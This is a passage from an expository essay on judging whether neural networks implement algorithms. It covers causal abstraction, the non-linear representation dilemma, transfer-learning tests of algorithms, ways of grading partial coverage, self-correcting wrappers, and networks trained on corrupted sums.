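- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0.

An interchange intervention on B2 runs the circuit on one input but gives B2 the value it has on another:

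| Run | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First input, with B2 from the second | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0, but the circuit predicts 1 for the mixed run. A network can't output 1 by repeating the answer from either input.

Testing a network against the circuit takes four steps:

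1. Assign a separate group of units to each variable. Some units may be left over.
2. Specify how to read the variable's value from its units.
3. Run the network on the first input, overwrite the units for B2 with their values from the second, and let the calculation continue.
4. Compare the output with the circuit's prediction.

If the network and the circuit agree on all such interventions, the circuit is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It leaves out details of the network but correctly reproduces the effects of changing the network's states.

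Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network as an example. One of its units holds the larger of 0 and A3 − A4, and another holds the larger of 0 and A4 − A3. These values are equal only when A3 = A4, so equal values mean that B2 is 1. The two units hold 1 and 0 on the first input above, and 0 and 0 on the second. Copying the two zeros into the first run lowers the output to 0, which stands for C = 1, as the circuit predicts.

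The units of a trained network seldom correspond this neatly to an algorithm's variables. In earlier work on this task, researchers found no groups of units in a trained network that matched the circuit's variables. They found a match only after a rotation, which treats the units' values as the coordinates of a point and describes that point with new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, a reversible recoding of the network's states, before matching. They hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation.

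Translations can make very different procedures count as the same. In another circuit from Geiger and colleagues, D1 is 1 if the first pair match, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. No variable in this circuit separately records whether the second pair match, but an observer can work it out, because the second pair match exactly when D1 = D2. "Set B2 to 1" then translates as "make D2 copy D1". Under this recoding the second circuit implements the first, although Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that it does not.

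### A match between any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the recoding may be as complex as one likes, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations (unit values) in any layer.
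- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. Under the right recoding, each of these interventions has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Under the second assumption, each layer resembles Chalmers's input memory, because it distinguishes all inputs and so contains a complete record of them. A complicated recoding can then calculate the algorithm's variables from that record, just as the person who matched tapes with "even" and "odd" did the counting. Requiring several independent parts no longer helps, because the recoding can create the parts.

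The second assumption doesn't hold for every network. In the modular-addition networks of He and colleagues, (5, 9) and (9, 5) produce identical activations after the network adds the two numbers' codes. If an algorithm has a variable that holds the first number, copying that variable from a run on (9, 5) into a run on (5, 9) should change the sum from 14 to 18. In the network, the copied activations are the same as the ones they replace, so the output stays at 14, and no recoding of those layers can make it 18. Sutter and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers don't have this problem. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

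The theorem shows that a recoding exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained recodings and measured their *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. They compared unrecoded units, rotations, and non-linear recodings produced by a reversible neural network.

On the same-relation task, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With non-linear recodings, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, which removed the difference that might have shown where the network makes the comparisons. The fit exceeded 80% with the most complex recodings even on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, which first copies the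 first object, stayed at around 50% with every recoding. The researchers suspect that their recoding network was too small for it.

A second task used the Pythia language models. A sentence introduces two people, then one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the receiver's name. Only the larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned to do this. But non-linear recodings also matched an algorithm for the task to models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learned the task. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size.

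These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't have learned a method for choosing names, so the recoding must have supplied it. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network unless something limits the recoding.

### Limits on the matching

A simple limit is to allow only rotations and other linear recodings. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the linear recoding rose as the model learned the task, while the most complex recoding was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so some of their accuracy may have come from the recodings rather than the model. According to Geiger and colleagues, at least one kind of small network, trained to repeat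 sequences of symbols, stores information non-linearly, which a strictly linear test would miss.

*Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, by Campbell and Yang, describes another limit, proposed by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Nobody may make up the matching after the machine runs to fit the results, and the matching must hold for every input. This excludes Putnam's rock but not the machine with the tape, because anyone could write down the rule "an odd number of 1s on the tape means 'odd'" in advance, and it holds for every input.

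Geiger and colleagues are less worried by the theorem. They think a recoding that shows which internal changes have which effects is useful for controlling one well-defined behaviour, however odd it looks, and they are inclined to accept that such a system implements the algorithm. But they think explanations of complex systems should also predict what happens in new cases, and for that purpose they would match the algorithm only to states that play a natural part in how the system works.

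One result from Sutter and colleagues supports this restriction. They trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its interchange accuracy was low, although their recodings had worked on new sentences with familiar names. The recoding had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for any name. They describe the perfect match in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on complete information about the network and its states.

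### Internal states as predictors of errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a matched internal state can predict which new inputs a model will get right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion weights, on five tasks:

- choosing the receiver's name, as in the Pythia experiment
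- judging whether a price falls within a given range
- recalling facts (RAVEL)
- answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU)
- following instructions (UnlearnHP)

For each task, they started with an algorithm, or part of one, that earlier researchers had proposed, and used rotations to find its variables in the model. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, then checked whether those variables still played the same role in the computation on a new input.

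Suppose a test sentence introduces Anna and Ben, and then Ben gives someone a coin. The correct answer is Anna, the first of the two names. The method copies the internal state that should encode "first" into runs on other sentences, all of which the model normally gets right. If the state does encode "first", the model should now answer each of these with the first name in that sentence. The more reliably this happens, the more confidence the method assigns to the model's answer to the test sentence.

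For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the inputs in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy but didn't change how the task should be solved. They compared counterfactual simulation with other methods, including the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its own answer. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The confidence column shows the best version of that measure they tried.

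| Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Names task in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Different worked examples before a factual question | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text added to a multiple-choice question | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
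| Instructions reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes. Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, they could explain how the model selects an option but not how it solves problems in law or algebra. On unchanged multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

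This is good evidence that some internal states can help predict answers outside the original test. But it doesn't show that rotations predict better than more complex recodings, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare the two. They also found that some early-layer states with high interchange accuracy predicted errors poorly. A likely reason is that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. So a well-matched variable shows that one step works, but a later step can still fail.

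The method also relies on ordinary testing, because it needs inputs that the model answers correctly, both to find the variables and to provide the runs into which it copies them. Someone must already know the right answers for those inputs.

### Algorithms identified by later learning

Besides looking for internal parts, researchers can distinguish procedures that give the same answers by testing what a network learns most quickly when it gets a new task. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) do this in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*. They trained 100 small networks on the function 2x + 2, for inputs from −50 to 50. A network could compute this function by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 to x and then doubling the sum, as in 2(x + 1).

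The two procedures need different changes to compute other functions:

| Original procedure | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One: multiply by 4 | Two: multiply by 4 and add 4 |
| 2(x + 1) | Two: add ½ first and multiply by 4 | One: multiply by 4 |

A network that uses 2x + 2 should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and a network that uses 2(x + 1) should do the opposite. Morrison and colleagues trained copies of each network on six such pairs of functions, up to 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They classified a network only if at least five of the six pairs pointed to the same procedure. On this test, 13 networks used 2x + 2, 54 used 2(x + 1), and the other 33 were unclassified.

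The networks' accuracy did not distinguish these classes on the original inputs or on the new ranges from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600, as expected, because both procedures give the same answer for every number. Standard comparisons of the networks' activations and weights did not reliably separate the classes either. The intermediate values x + 1 and 2x could both be read perfectly from all three hidden layers, since each is easy to calculate from the input or the output.

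If each of the six comparisons were a coin toss, a network would have a 21.9% chance of being classed, and the chance of 67 or more networks out of 100 being classed would be less than 1 in 10^13. The networks clearly have stable preferences. But the six comparisons for one network are closely related, so a single tendency could determine all of them. The comparisons don't show that this tendency comes from the order in which the network adds and multiplies.

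Morrison and colleagues describe a hand-built network whose parts double the input and then add 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned functions such as 4x + 2 faster than functions such as 4x + 4, which agrees with how its parts work. With a learning rule that also pushed the weights toward one another, the order reversed. If what a network learns faster shows which algorithm it uses, then this network, with the same weights, would be using 2x + 2 under the first rule and 2(x + 1) under the second.

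One response is that the test gives the wrong result in the second case. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, instead proposes that learning speed determines whether a network implements an algorithm, and accepts that the algorithm then depends on the learning rule. This is a problem if M is a mechanism with fixed weights, because learning speed also depends on a rule for changing them. A pocket calculator, which can't learn, would have no algorithm by this definition, although Morrison and colleagues would allow other methods in such cases.

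The proposal offers a way to distinguish memorised outputs from a rule. Morrison notes that a network which had memorised its outputs would have to change each one separately, so it should learn neither of the new functions faster. For example, to switch from a + b to a + b + 1 modulo 113, a complete table needs all 12,769 entries changed, while the add-and-subtract rule needs one extra step. But a learner that can add a step after the table could just add 1 to whatever the table returns. The number of changes therefore depends on what the learner can alter, which is the same difficulty as with the hand-built network.

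### Internal evidence and coverage

The criterion needs no conditionals about internal states or further training if it only has to identify mechanisms that are correct throughout the domain. Such conditionals become necessary when the claim is also about how the mechanism gets its answers, as in the choice between the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

Causal abstraction can't replace coverage, because it includes coverage. The algorithm and the network must give the same output even without an intervention, so if an algorithm for addition is an exact causal abstraction of M on every input, M adds correctly on every input. Proving the abstraction by testing also takes more work than establishing coverage. For addition modulo 113, full coverage takes 12,769 runs, while an interchange intervention on a single variable can use any of about 163 million pairs of inputs.

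In practice, researchers test only a sample of interventions, so the choice of inputs matters as it does in ordinary tests. In the one-column adder, they could find the state that carries a 1 into the hundreds column, copy it from one sum to another, and see the hundreds digit change as the correct algorithm predicts. This would work every time if no column in their test sums added up to nine. Their account of the carry would then be well tested, but the machine would still answer 302 instead of 402 to 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to nine.

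An internal account can nevertheless support conclusions about inputs that nobody has run. If researchers established that the adder's carry into the hundreds depends only on the two tens digits, they could predict that it will get 147 + 255 wrong, which they could not do from a list of its correct answers.

The complete table of sums is harder to exclude. If the matching is unrestricted, a recoding can calculate any step of addition from the table's row and column numbers, so the table implements the add-and-subtract rule. Requiring the matching to predict new answers doesn't help, because the table and the rule always give the same answers. Only a different kind of restriction, such as a limit on how much the recoding may calculate, could separate the two.

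## How to grade partial coverage

Under the strict criterion, a mechanism that misses one sum in a million fails, and so does one that misses nearly all of them. Most trained networks are wrong on some untrained inputs, so evaluators usually want a grade as well as a pass or fail. Two mechanisms from earlier show how the possible grades differ. The one-column adder loses any carry that has to pass through a column whose digits sum to nine. The table holds a random 30% of the sums modulo 113 and guesses the rest.

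### Five measures

- The *proportion right* is the share of inputs that the mechanism answers correctly, either in the whole domain or in its untrained part.
- The *worst case* is the chance of a right answer on the input where that chance is lowest.
- A *profile* gives a separate proportion for each type of input.
- The *limit* is the value that the proportion approaches as the inputs get longer.
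- The *gain* compares the proportion right, s, with the proportion b that a memorising mechanism would reach. It equals (s − b)/(1 − b), which is 0 for a mechanism that does no better than the memoriser and 1 for a perfect one.

| Measure | One-column adder | 30% table with guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion right | 82.6% of random five-digit sums | 30.6% of all pairs, 0.9% of untrained pairs |
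| Worst case | 0% | 0.9% |
| Profile | 0% if a carry enters a column of nine, otherwise 100% | About 30.6% for sums below 113 and for larger ones |
| Limit | 0% | None, because the domain is finite |
| Gain | 0.826 on random five-digit sums | 0 on untrained pairs |

Grading by worst-case accuracy puts the table above the adder if the table guesses afresh each time. The table then has a 1 in 113 chance of being right on any missing pair, while the adder always gets 147 + 255 wrong. A mechanism that always gives the same answer to the same input can only have a worst-case accuracy of 0% or 100%, so for such mechanisms this grade is also pass or fail.

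The limit is no better as a grade, because the adder gets the same 0% as a machine that prints 5 for every sum. The rate of decline is more useful. In long sums, each extra column multiplies the adder's score by about 0.953. The factor is 0.55 for the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and 0.1 for a machine that guesses every digit.

The gain depends on which memoriser serves as the baseline. The adder has no training set, so its baseline is a random guess, which is almost never right on a five-digit sum. For a network trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113, the obvious baseline is a table of those sums. But if the network's design ignores the order of the two numbers, it can answer about 29.7% of the untrained pairs from sums stored in the opposite order. A network that did only this would have a gain of about 0.3 over the plain table and 0 over a table that also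 ignores order.

### A domain made of successes

An evaluator could avoid percentages by saying that a mechanism has a fully general algorithm for a smaller domain. This is a sensible way to describe a calculator that adds numbers of up to eight digits. But if any set of inputs can be the domain, the evaluator can always pick the correctness set, where every mechanism is perfect. The 30% table would then have a general algorithm for its own entries, and the machine that prints 5 would have one for all sums that equal 5.

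The natural fix is to require a description of the domain that doesn't refer to which answers the mechanism gets right. This excludes "the sums that the adder gets right" but allows "the sums in which no column adding up to nine is directly left of a column adding up to ten or more", although both describe the same sums. This distinction seems reasonable, because anyone can check a sum's digits without running the adder.

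The repair is too weak, because a list of the table's 3,830 pairs doesn't mention which answers the table gets right either, and the table is perfect on that list. The description therefore also has to be short. Specifying a random 3,830 pairs out of 12,769 takes about 11,250 bits, nearly one bit for every pair in the domain, while the condition on the adder's sums fits in one sentence and covers infinitely many sums.

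Even a short description can fit by luck if the evaluator looks for it after seeing the answers. The guessing table has a chance of about 0.306^m of being right on all of m given pairs. There are 2^k descriptions of k bits, so the expected number that pick out m pairs and happen to fit is at most:

2^k × 0.306^m

This falls below 1 when m is more than about 0.59 × k. A search through all 100-bit descriptions could easily find one that covers 50 pairs, all of them successes, but the chance of finding one that covers 100 pairs, all of them successes, is less than 1 in 10^21.

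A programmer could also fill in the table row by row, with every sum whose first number is 33 or less. The table would then have 3,842 entries, and "the first number is at most 33" would be a short and accurate description of where it is right. The repair therefore prevents empty claims about domains but doesn't distinguish a table from a rule. If those rows were also the training set, the smaller domain would contain no untrained inputs, so success there would not be evidence of generality.

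### Silence and error

The calculator shows an error for numbers too long for it to handle. A table can similarly print nothing when an entry is missing. The 30% table is then right on 30.0% of the pairs and never wrong. Guessing the missing entries raises the share of correct answers to 30.6% but adds about 8,860 wrong ones.

The proportion right hides this difference, so a grade should count right answers, wrong answers and silences separately. Suppose an engineer changes the one-column adder so that it refuses any sum with a column of nine. On random five-digit sums, the results are:

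| | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adder | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Cautious adder | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the original adder averages 0.826 − 0.174c points per sum and the cautious one averages 0.590. The cautious adder is the better choice when c is above about 1.35.

Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and can't do, has separate notions for algorithms that sometimes give no answer and algorithms that sometimes give a wrong one. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, consider algorithms that have to say whether a number belongs to a given set. They measure failures by *density*, the share of the numbers from 0 to n on which the algorithm fails, in the limit as n grows. A set is *generically computable* if some algorithm never gives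 a wrong answer and gives no answer only on numbers of density zero. It is *coarsely computable* if some algorithm always answers and is wrong only on numbers of density zero. *Density-1-bounding and quasiminimality in the generic degrees* (2015) compares coarse computability with taking shortcuts that sacrifice accuracy for speed.

Neither property implies the other. Jockusch and Schupp's methods give an example of a set that is coarsely but not generically computable:

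1. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.
2. Sort the positive whole numbers into groups. Group 0 contains the odd numbers, group 1 the numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4, group 2 those divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on. The groups make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of all numbers.
3. Put every number in group k into the set if program k eventually stops, and leave the whole group out if it doesn't.
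4. To decide whether n belongs to the set, find its group k, run program k for n steps, and answer yes if it has stopped by then.

If program k takes a thousand steps to stop, this method is wrong only about the members of group k below a thousand. Each group therefore contains finitely many errors, and the errors together have density zero. But an algorithm that is never wrong and answers on almost all numbers would have to give an answer on at least one number in every group. That answer would determine whether program k stops, and no algorithm can determine this for every k. The survey *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) gives the general form of this result.

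The same problem looks almost solved when it is encoded as the set of all numbers 2^k for which program k eventually stops. An algorithm can then answer "no" for every number that isn't a power of 2 and give no answer for the rest. Only 20 of the numbers from 1 to a million are powers of 2, so the algorithm answers for the other 999,980 and is never wrong. But its answers give no information about which programs stop. As Jockusch and Schupp point out, generic computability depends on how information is distributed in a set, and one such algorithm works for uncountably many sets.

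High coverage can therefore come from how a task's hard cases are distributed. A test of addition in which most sums need no carry has the same weakness. Density also ignores any finite number of errors. A program that was wrong on every sum of up to 100 digits and right on all longer ones would have an error density of zero, although it would be useless in practice. Density is a poor grade for real mechanisms, but the separate treatment of silence and error still applies to them.

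### A wrapper that corrects errors

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on all of them. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, called *self-correction*, and Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains it. Suppose the target function multiplies by a fixed number a modulo a prime p, and M is wrong on 5% of the inputs. A second program, the *wrapper*, uses M to find ax:

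1. It chooses a random number r from 0 to p − 1.
2. It runs M on x + r and on r, both modulo p, and subtracts the second output from the first.
3. It repeats this with a new r until it has 11 results, and returns the most common one.

If M's outputs for x + r and r are both right, their difference modulo p is a(x + r) − ar = ax. For a = 5, p = 113 and x = 40, the right answer is 87. With r = 7, M should give 9 for 47 and 35 for 7. The wrapper subtracts 35 from 9 to get −26, which is 87 modulo 113, so it finds the answer for 40 without running M on 40.

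Whatever x is, x + r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, and so is r. Each output is therefore wrong with probability 5%, and the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 10%. The majority can be wrong only if six or more of the 11 results are:

the sum of C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.0003

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k results out of 11. The combined system is therefore wrong at most about 0.03% of the time on every input, including those that M always gets wrong. The proportion of correct answers rises from 95% to at least 99.97% overall, and from 0% to at least 99.97% on the worst inputs.

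The guarantee holds only if M is right often enough. If M errs on a quarter of the inputs or more, as many as half of the results could be wrong. When both factors vary, the wrapper has to split both and combine four outputs, and Warmbrand's version allows M to err on at most one input in 16.

Users can check that M is good enough without a list of right answers. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) describes a test for programs that multiply whole numbers by a constant b. Since b(x + y) = bx + by, the test picks random numbers and checks whether the program's output for x + y equals the sum of its outputs for x and y. If a program is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, about 1,300 such checks will catch it at least three times out of four.

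It is unclear whether M deserves credit for the corrected answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use related methods against backdoors, which are inputs on which an attacker has secretly made a model misbehave. They stress that the method relies on properties of the right answers, not of the model. In a related setting with strings of bits, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that if a circuit passes a linearity test, its corrected version is exactly linear. If M were meant to multiply by 5 but multiplied by 6 on 95% of inputs, the wrapper would turn it into a nearly perfect program for multiplying by 6.

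The wrapper only adds and subtracts and has no value for a, so it still needs M to supply a number, but only one. Devadas and Rubinfeld remark that one of their testers in effect learns the constant from the program.

In modular addition, the wrapper can do the addition itself. Suppose the 30% table gives no answer for missing pairs. To find a + b, a wrapper can draw random r and s until the table has entries for both (a + r, b + s) and (r, s), which takes about 11 draws on average, and then subtract the second entry from the first. The result is always right, so the 30% table now seems to cover all 12,769 pairs. However, a wrapper that can add r to a can also add b to a directly, so it doesn't need the table. This wrapper fails Warmbrand's requirement that a corrector be "different", meaning that apart from its calls to M it must run faster than any correct program for the target function.

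In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the program P also does the wrapper's arithmetic. To add x and y, the wrapper uses P to find x + u and y − u for a random u, then uses P again to add the two results. If P is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. The errors have to be scattered because the final step always adds two numbers whose total is x + y. If P were wrong on every pair that adds up to 17, no choice of u would help when x + y is 17.

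A fair grader treats M and the combined system as two mechanisms, because the wrapper doesn't change M's correctness set, just as a calculator doesn't improve its owner's mental arithmetic. But if the repeated attempts and the vote take place inside M, they are part of M and count in its favour. The networks that He and colleagues studied, for example, get their answers by adding up many noisy units.

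### Networks trained on wrong sums

A network can also be right on nearly all untrained inputs and wrong on many trained ones. Doshi and colleagues produced such networks in 2023 by replacing some training answers with random numbers. In their main example, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on half of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97, and 35% of the training answers were random.

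Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the random ones, and was right on nearly all untrained pairs. About 1,630 training answers were wrong, so the network was right on roughly 83% of the whole domain. The guessing table, by contrast, is right on every trained pair and wrong on almost every untrained pair.

With strong weight decay, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers and gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs, though it was never trained on those sums. Its training accuracy, measured against the answers it was given, settled near 65%, while its accuracy on untrained pairs was 100%. An evaluator who looked only at training accuracy would have mistaken this improvement for a decline.

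Doshi and colleagues then removed hidden units one at a time from the network that had learned both. They ordered the units by how strongly their weights concentrated on a single frequency, a sign of the rotation procedure. When they removed the least concentrated units first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but stayed accurate on untrained pairs and on the correct part of the training set. When they removed the most concentrated units first, accuracy on untrained pairs fell and the wrong answers remained. They concluded that separate groups of units did the memorising and the adding.

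Later work suggests that the two are often harder to separate. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At 80%, the training set contains only about 1,280 correct sums, or 10% of the table. The networks answered untrained pairs poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights and deleted the rest, accuracy on untrained pairs became nearly perfect. The deleted part, run by itself, mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

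Liu and Lu also tried sorting whole units into a memorising and a generalising group. This improved accuracy on untrained pairs, but much less than filtering by frequency did, so a single unit must often help with both memorising and generalising. Their networks mainly used a different type of hidden unit from Doshi and colleagues' networks, which may explain part of the difference.

Like Swaroop's rebuilt networks, the filtered network is a different mechanism from the one training produced, so its accuracy doesn't raise the original network's grade. The filter is also a little like the self-correcting wrapper, because it builds in the knowledge that a good solution uses one frequency per unit, although the frequencies come from the trained weights.

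In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found something similar in small transformers that add four-digit numbers. They used 40,000 training sums, 5% of which had answers with every digit wrong, and looked mainly at the first digit of the model's answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although no training example had given that digit for those sums. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while staying accurate on new sums.

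The finished model still worked out the correct digit before giving the wrong one. Du and colleagues applied the model's output step to its earlier layers to see which digit each layer favoured. On the corrupted sums, the third layer of four favoured the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly. They also found that the model spread the wrong answers over several input symbols and intermediate results, rather than looking them up from a simple key.

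When such a model gets a trained pair wrong, the error is therefore poor evidence that the model can't add. The error still counts, since someone who enters that sum will get a wrong answer. But it reflects what the training set contained more than how the model adds in general, which is a reason to report results on trained and untrained inputs separately.

### Threshold, degree or profile

Doshi and colleagues classify a network as generalising if it answers at least 90% of the untrained pairs correctly. The threshold is convenient for sorting hundreds of networks, most of which score far above or below it. It means little for a mechanism near the threshold, because 89.9% and 90.1% describe almost the same behaviour.

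A threshold is better justified when it comes from a decision about whether to use the mechanism. If a right answer gains the user 1, a wrong one loses c, and doing without the mechanism gains and loses nothing, the mechanism is worth using when its score is above c/(1 + c). The threshold is 90% if a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, and 99.9% if it loses 999 times as much. The one-column adder is worth using on random five-digit sums as long as c is below about 4.7. These thresholds depend on the user's gains and losses, so they don't mark the point at which a mechanism starts to have an algorithm.

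Grading by degree, such as the proportion of correct answers, avoids an arbitrary cutoff and allows comparisons, but very different mechanisms can get the same score. The adder is right on 82.6% of random five-digit sums, and the network that memorised random answers is right on about 83% of its domain. The adder's errors come from a fault in its rule, and an engineer would have to change how it carries to remove them. The network's errors come from particular bad examples, and strong weight decay in training was enough to prevent them.

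A profile keeps these cases apart, so it is the best of the three as a general verdict. It takes more work to produce because each type of input needs its own tests. If none fails, 3,000 tests are enough to put the error rate for one type below about 0.1%, so testing 20 types this way takes 60,000 tests. Each type also needs a short description that doesn't refer to how the mechanism performed, or the profile becomes a list of successes and failures.

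No single way of sorting inputs into types suits every mechanism. Sorting by whether a carry enters a column whose digits sum to nine suits the adder, but it wouldn't help with the network of Doshi and colleagues, which would probably score about 83% on any type defined by the numbers alone. Its errors stand out only when the evaluator separates untrained pairs, pairs trained with correct answers, and pairs trained with random answers. The network is right on nearly all pairs in the first two groups and on about 1% of those in the third.
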